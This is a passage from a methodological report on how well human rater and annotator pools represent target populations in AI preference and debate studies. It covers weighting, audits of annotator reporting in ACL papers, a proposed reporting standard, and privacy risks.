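| Did not finish high school | 3.1% | 4.0% | 12.0% |
| Graduate or professional degree | 20.8% | 19.5% | 12.3% |

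Weighting nearly corrected the balance of women and men but hardly changed the excess of highly educated people. If education affects vaccination, the vaccination rate among women in the survey will differ from the rate among women in general, even when the weighted sample has the right proportion of women.

Comparisons between groups can be wrong for the same reason. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports that the survey correctly found American women more likely than men to be vaccinated, but underestimated the gap. Changing the proportions of women and men can't fix this, because the estimated vaccination rates within each group are wrong. A preference study could also underestimate how much older and younger people disagree if it recruits both from the same online panel.

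### Extreme weights

Suppose a group makes up 20% of the target population but only two of 100 raters. Reweighting gives each of the two a weight of 10, and the effective sample size falls to about 38. If one of them changed their mind, the overall result would move by 10 percentage points.

Researchers can limit the largest weights or merge small groups with similar ones. Both make the result more stable, but the weighted pool no longer fully matches the target population. Recruiting more people from the small group is better because it improves the match and adds information. HUMAINE did this by recruiting roughly equal numbers from each of its groups before adjusting the results.

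### Missing population data

Researchers can weight only by traits whose frequency in the target population is known. Eckman and colleagues point out that weighting reduces bias only if the traits are related to people's ratings, and that good population figures for such traits are hard to find. Raters also sometimes give inaccurate information about themselves.

National statistics cover age and sex well, but no census records attitudes such as concern for protecting vulnerable people, which was the clearest predictor of ratings in one of the datasets described earlier. Petrova and colleagues describe all of HUMAINE's population shares as census data, but neither the US nor the UK census collects data on party support, so the political shares must come from another source. A large representative survey could supply figures for attitudes if it used the same questions as the preference study.

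Population figures and patterns of bias can also go out of date. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared German surveys of COVID-19 vaccination with official records. Most surveys from the first months of the campaign underestimated the vaccination rate, possibly because of who chose to respond, while later ones mostly overestimated it. An upward correction that fixed the early estimates would have made most later ones worse. The population of AI users is changing quickly, so weights that suit this year's users may not suit next year's.

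## What studies report and what they should report

Other researchers can reweight a result, or repeat a study with different people, only if they know who took part and under what conditions. Two audits from June 2026 measured how often papers on language technology give this information. Reporting has improved since 2018, but most papers still leave out details readers need to judge how far a result generalises.

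### What two audits found

In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) examined 2,667 tasks in which annotators labelled, wrote or judged text. In 13% of the tasks, annotators compared items, as raters do in a preference study. The tasks came from 1,603 papers that appeared in publications of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main academic society, between 2018 and 2025. The team searched titles and abstracts for 34 terms, such as "human evaluation" and "crowdworker", then used Gemini 3.1 Pro to record what each paper reported.

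| Detail reported | Tasks, 2018–2021 | Tasks, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of annotators | 49% | 68% |
| Whether annotators received pay | 37% | 63% |
| Exact pay | 18% | 32% |
| A measure of agreement | 34% | 42% |
| Language proficiency | 18% | 26% |
| Training | 13% | 21% |
| Country of residence | 12% | 15% |
| Gender | 1% | 8% |
| Age | 1% | 7% |
| Political orientation | 0.1% | 0.7% |

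The training figures count only papers that describe some training, so the rest may have provided none or just not mentioned it.

To check Gemini's coding, 12 researchers coded 72 tasks from 41 other papers by hand and settled their disagreements. After allowing for chance, Gemini's agreement with the final codes was 0.61, where 1 is perfect, and the researchers' agreement with each other was 0.59. Gemini's agreement was high on gender (0.87) and age (0.86), reasonable on training (0.69) and pay (0.68), and poor on annotators' expertise (0.40) and where they were recruited (0.38). The finding that about 90% of tasks report a recruitment source is therefore less reliable than the figures in the table.

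Gemini counted annotators' education as reported for 22% of tasks in the earlier period and 47% in the later one, but this rise is partly due to a coding rule. The researchers had instructed Gemini to count education as reported whenever the annotators were experts, and the share of tasks with expert annotators rose from 19% to 37%. If Gemini always followed the rule, education was reported for annotators not classed as experts in only 3% of tasks in the earlier period and 10% in the later one.

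The keyword search favours papers that feature human annotation prominently, so the true rates across all ACL papers may be lower. Kunilovskaya and colleagues compared their selection with a random sample of 3,000 papers. Where the two differed significantly, the gap averaged about 5 percentage points and the largest was 18, but the gaps went in both directions.

In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) studied a narrower group of papers, closer to preference studies, in which people judged longer AI-written texts such as dialogues, summaries and stories. They started with 9,172 ACL conference papers from 2023–2025 and narrowed these to 1,891 using keywords and then a vote among three AI models. They read a sample of 356 papers from 2024 and 2025 and found that 284 met their criteria. The AI models probably missed few papers, since only three of 50 that they had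 rejected for lacking human evaluation included it.

Among the 284 papers:

- 77% gave the number of annotators, and the median was three
- 85% gave the number of items, and the median was 170
- 46% reported a measure of agreement
- 35% named a recruitment platform
- 29% reported pay
- 29% gave no demographic information at all
- 19% discussed the limitations of their human evaluation
- 9% reported statistical measures
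- none used a power analysis to set the sample size.

More than half the papers reported seven or fewer of the 20 details that Mei and colleagues looked for. The coding was lenient, because a paper got credit for any information about a detail, however incomplete. For example, calling annotators "students" or "domain experts" counted as demographic information.

Five people did the coding, mostly on separate papers. The published reliability test covers only five papers. On those, three coders agreed with the two lead researchers on 81% of yes-or-no questions, with an agreement score of 0.51 after correcting for chance. Mei and colleagues' sample paragraph, written to show others how to report an evaluation, appears to describe the same test but gives 73% and 0.54.

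The two audits mostly agree where they measured similar things. About 9% of all the papers that Mei and colleagues read reported annotators' gender, compared with 8% of recent tasks in the larger audit, by Kunilovskaya and colleagues. The figures for annotator agreement (46% and 42%) and pay (29%, and 32% for exact pay) are also close. The audits differ more on country of residence (6% and 15%), probably because Kunilovskaya and colleagues also counted indirect clues, such as an American employer.

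Typical samples are small for any conclusion about people in general. If three annotators each rate 170 items, they produce 510 ratings. If each person's ratings have a correlation of 0.1 with one another, the 510 ratings give only about as much information about the average rating as 28 independent ratings would.

### Existing standards

Several standards already cover parts of this problem. In 2018, Bender and Friedman proposed data statements, short descriptions that accompany a language dataset. ACL Rolling Review, which manages peer review for ACL conferences, describes them as covering the basic demographic and geographic characteristics of the people who produced the data and the population they are meant to represent. Readers can therefore use a data statement to spot a mismatch between the participant pool and the target population, but not to tell whether the mismatch affects the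 results.

ACL's Responsible NLP Research checklist dates from 2022. Authors answer questions about:

- the instructions, including any warnings about risks
- recruitment and pay
- consent
- ethics review
- the annotators' basic demographic and geographic characteristics.

Researchers may answer "no" on the checklist if they give a reason. Another question covers the limits of a paper's claims, but its examples are datasets, languages and repeated runs rather than people. None of the questions about annotators covers how many took part or whom the researchers excluded, so a paper could satisfy the checklist without disclosing that three people did all the rating.

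*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) is much more demanding. Its 33 guidelines apply to experiments that randomly assign people to work with or without AI. Under these guidelines, researchers should define the target population, particularly by expertise and familiarity with AI, and compare it with the people they recruited. They should also count and explain all exclusions, show the results with and without the excluded people, describe the setting, and state where the findings should not be applied.

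The guidelines include a template for conclusions, with slots for the population and task, the kind of AI access, the estimated effect with its confidence interval, the comparison condition and the study period. The template ends by stating the scope beyond which more evidence is needed. A conclusion such as "Debate helps people judge claims" leaves nearly every slot empty.

The guidelines also set a stricter threshold for new causal claims, p < 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. Rahman and colleagues found a 10-point lead for debate over consultancy, which meets this threshold if every session counts as independent (p ≈ 0.001) but not with the allowance for repeated judgments described earlier (p ≈ 0.01). Carro and colleagues reported an improvement after debate at p = 0.028, which would count only as suggestive.

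These guidelines suit oversight experiments better than preference studies, which often have no control condition. A proposal from psychology applies to both. In *Constraints on Generality (COG)*, Simons, Shoda and Lindsay (2017) recommended that the discussion section of every empirical paper identify and justify its target populations, including those of situations and materials as well as people. Without such a statement, they argue, readers assume the broadest possible generalisation. The InstructGPT paper came close to including one when it described whose preferences its method had matched.

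These statements can also settle in advance what would count as repeating a study. In *Constraints on generality statements are needed to define direct replication* (2018), the same researchers point out that people often can't agree on this afterwards, because they interpret differences in procedure flexibly. This is a particular problem in AI research, where the original model may no longer be available. A failure with a newer model counts against a finding if the team stated that it should hold for any debaters at least as capable as GPT-4, but only shows the finding's limits if the team claimed it for GPT-4 alone.

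A statement of limits can also be too broad. Researchers who tested 50 students could name "all adults" as their target population and appear to have met the requirement. Reviewers therefore need to check that a paper both names a target population and justifies it.

### Whether checklists change what researchers report

There is little evidence that the ACL checklist changed reporting. Kunilovskaya and colleagues scored each task by the share of relevant details its paper reported. Average scores rose steadily from 2018 to 2021, increased slightly in 2022, when the checklist appeared, and then rose more slowly. The team found no evidence of a substantial immediate improvement. The difference between the two columns of the table above may therefore not be due to the checklist, since scores were already rising before it existed.

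This is weak evidence that the checklist had no effect. The analysis covers only eight years and has no comparison group of similar conferences without a checklist. According to NAACL's *New checklist for Responsible NLP Research*, the organisers based the checklist largely on earlier ones, including a 2021 checklist from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, so some authors may have changed their habits before 2022. Differences between the three largest ACL conferences also narrowed after 2022, which might mean the checklist helped the weaker ones catch up.

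Weak enforcement could plausibly explain a small effect. Authors fill in the checklist themselves, and Mei and colleagues write that reviewers rarely audit such answers. ACL has since made the answers easier to check. Under the policy announced in ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025), accepted papers include the completed checklist, starting with that year's EMNLP conference. Mei and colleagues finished their hand coding before the conference, and the larger audit ends in 2025, so neither can show whether publishing the answers makes authors more careful.

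Requirements that outsiders can verify may work better. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites a 2026 study by Miske and others, which found that journals requiring data sharing publish more reproducible results, though those journals may differ in other ways too. Conference organisers could get clearer evidence by checking a random selection of submissions against their checklists, then comparing the final versions of checked and unchecked papers.

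### A proposed standard

The standard below is this report's own synthesis of the documents above and the evidence on rater pools. Nobody has adopted or tested it. Each column covers a broader claim than the one before and adds to that column's requirements.

| | Every study | Add for a claim about a named population | Add for a claim about people in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Target population** | Whom the claim covers | Why the pool can represent them | Where the result might fail |
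| **Recruitment and exclusions** | Source, dates, pay, screening and training; numbers who started, left, failed checks and remained | Results with and without the people excluded | The same for the second pool |
| **Counts** | People, items, topics, and judgments per person; margins of error that allow for repeated judgments | People in each group used for weighting | Enough topics to estimate how much the result varies |
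| **Setting** | Instructions, interface, time limit, AI model and version, and source of the answers | Differences from real use | Results from more than one procedure |
| **Rater traits** | Expertise, language, and any trait used for selection | Traits likely to change the result, and how common they are in the target population | The same traits in the second pool |
| **Results** | Unweighted | Weighted and unweighted, with the effective sample size | Results for each pool and a test of the difference |
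| **Replication** | Not required | Not required | The same materials in a second, different pool |

A developer whose raters only apply the company's guidelines would normally need just the first column, plus evidence that the raters apply them correctly. A claim that American chatbot users prefer one model also needs the second column, and a claim that debate makes people better judges needs all three.

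Studies should report weighted and unweighted results side by side, because weighting can make an estimate worse. If the two results differ greatly, readers can look for a few participants with very large weights. If they are similar, the recorded traits did not matter much, although an unrecorded trait still might.

The second pool should differ from the first in whatever seems most likely to change the result. For a debate experiment, professional fact-checkers would be more informative than another thousand members of the same online panel.

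Replicating an experiment in a second pool can't prove that an effect is the same everywhere. Suppose a team compares debate with consultancy among 770 people in each pool, the number needed to detect a 10-point effect. The margin of error on the difference between the two pools' effects would be about 10 points. The replication could show that debate backfires among professionals, but would probably miss a modest difference in how much it helps.

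### The standard applied to a debate study

Rahman and colleagues' study of COVID-19 claims is a useful test because its title, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, doesn't specify a particular population or topic.

| | Entry for the study |
|---|---|
| **Target population** | Americans on Prolific with firm mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 |
| **Recruitment and exclusions** | 650 surveyed, 158 shortlisted and 68 selected; all 68 judged consultancies, and the team invited 51 of the more thoughtful ones to judge debates |
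| **Counts** | 68 people, 121 claims, one topic, and 448 sessions with each method |
| **Setting** | GPT-4o argued over three rounds; judges could ask questions but not open its sources; consultancy always came first |
| **Rater traits** | Beliefs about COVID-19, age, education and politics |
| **Unweighted result** | Debate led by 10.1 points, with a margin of about 6 if sessions are independent |
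| **Weighted result** | 13.1 points in a population with 80% mainstream judges, or 6.8 with 80% sceptics |
| **Replication in a second pool** | None with the same claims and human judges |

Neither weighted figure applies to American adults in general, who include people without firm views.

The recruitment and setting entries show a more basic problem, which is that the team did not randomly assign judges to debate or consultancy. The template for randomised trials therefore does not fit, because it describes what assignment to a condition caused. A defensible conclusion is that these judges were about 10 points more accurate after GPT-4o debates than after earlier consultancies on COVID-19 claims, though practice and the selection of judges could explain some of the difference.

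To support the broader title, the team would first need to assign the methods at random. It could then add topics such as immigration or nuclear power, include people without firm views, and repeat the experiment in a different pool. Carro and colleagues found a similar but non-significant lead using other claims and another AI model, so their result is supporting evidence rather than the replication that the standard requires.

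### The cost of fuller reporting

Mei and colleagues want a basic record whenever a conclusion depends on human evaluation, though they accept that documentation takes time and that teams working on rapidly changing models may reasonably put speed first. Their sample paragraph covers most of the essentials in fewer than 200 words, and details such as full instructions can go in an appendix.

Most items in the first column take little effort to report, because researchers already know where they recruited raters, what they paid them and how many they excluded. Extra questions about raters would add only £200 if 500 people spent two minutes each on them at £12 an hour. Reconstructing this information a year later would take more work, and the vendor might no longer have it.

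A second participant pool could double the cost of collecting data. Small teams may be unable to afford one, particularly one made up of doctors or engineers. But they can still publish by limiting their claim to the people they studied, and another team can test it with other people. Requiring every study to use two pools would probably lead to fewer studies, with fewer people in each pool.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* argues against adopting only some of its requirements, because they depend on one another and strength in one area doesn't make up for a gap in another. For example, a plan to compare subgroups is of little use without enough people in each. This is a good objection to letting researchers choose the easiest requirements. It is a weaker objection to a standard that lowers its requirements for narrower claims, since a study of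 one pool can be sound evidence about that pool.

### Privacy and re-identification

Detailed reporting can make participants identifiable. Kunilovskaya and colleagues present a 2023 paper by Haber and others on detecting online attacks as an example of comprehensive reporting. The paper gives the nationality, ethnicity, languages, gender and age band of its 14 annotators. Five of them described their ethnicity in a way that no other annotator did.

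The excerpts report each trait separately, so readers can't tell which age or gender goes with which ethnicity. The risk of identifying participants would be greater if a dataset attached all these traits to every judgment. A colleague who knew that someone had taken part could then find that person's answers, which in a preference study might reveal views on religion, sexuality or politics.

A larger pool reduces this risk less than one might expect. If 1,000 raters were spread evenly across the 3,000 combinations of age, education, sex and state in the earlier example, about 72% would be the only rater with their combination. Real populations are less evenly spread, and a unique combination does not by itself reveal a name. But someone who knows that a neighbour took part may need only these four facts to find the neighbour's answers.

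Researchers can reduce the risk without hiding who took part:

- publish totals for each trait separately, in broad bands, and merge very small groups
- calculate the weighted results themselves and publish those instead of individual traits
- label each person's judgments with a random number, so that others can allow for repeated judgments without knowing anything else about the person
- give access to individual traits only to researchers who agree to protect them.

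Measures that protect participants' privacy also limit what outsiders can check. For example, someone who has only separate totals for age and education can't weight the results by the two in combination. Labelling participants with random numbers still leaves some risk that they could be identified, because a person's choices across many prompts may be distinctive.

The ACL checklist also covers how authors anonymised their data and whether the data include protected information, such as political views. Kunilovskaya and colleagues warn against letting demands for demographic details push researchers to collect sensitive data where it is unnecessary or unsafe. A study of whether people can spot errors in code probably doesn't need to ask about religion, but a study of how chatbots should discuss religion does, and it should let people decline to answer.

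### Demographic categories and better explanations

A reporting standard could encourage researchers to explain every disagreement by age, sex or ethnicity because those are the traits reported. They may then adjust for the wrong trait and mistakenly believe they have solved the problem. Average differences between demographic groups explained only one or two per cent of the variation in DIVE's harm ratings. In Many Labs 2, nationality was probably a proxy for local knowledge of which part of a city is wealthy.

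Without demographic questions, researchers would often lack data they need for weighting, and a team couldn't discover that a system serves one group badly for whatever reason.

The standard therefore requires studies to report traits that are likely to change the result and to give a reason for choosing each one. In the COVID-19 study, that might have meant asking participants a few questions about trust in advisers before the task. For experiments with AI more generally, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* predicts that expertise and familiarity with AI will matter most. This prediction is a reasonable starting point, but it still needs testing on human judges.

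Traits can also matter in combination. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology, in its *Guidelines and examples for writing an effective constraints on generality section*, advises authors not to discuss identity categories one at a time. DIVE's findings on young Black raters support this advice. But combining traits produces small groups, which give imprecise results and make individuals easier to identify. Researchers should choose a few combinations in advance and recruit enough people for each.

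When a demographic difference appears, researchers can test whether a more specific trait explains it. Suppose older raters prefer answer A 10 percentage points more often than younger ones, but the gap falls to 2 points among people who use chatbots equally often. Familiarity with chatbots is then a likelier explanation for the gap than age, and more useful for predicting preferences in a population where older people use chatbots every day.
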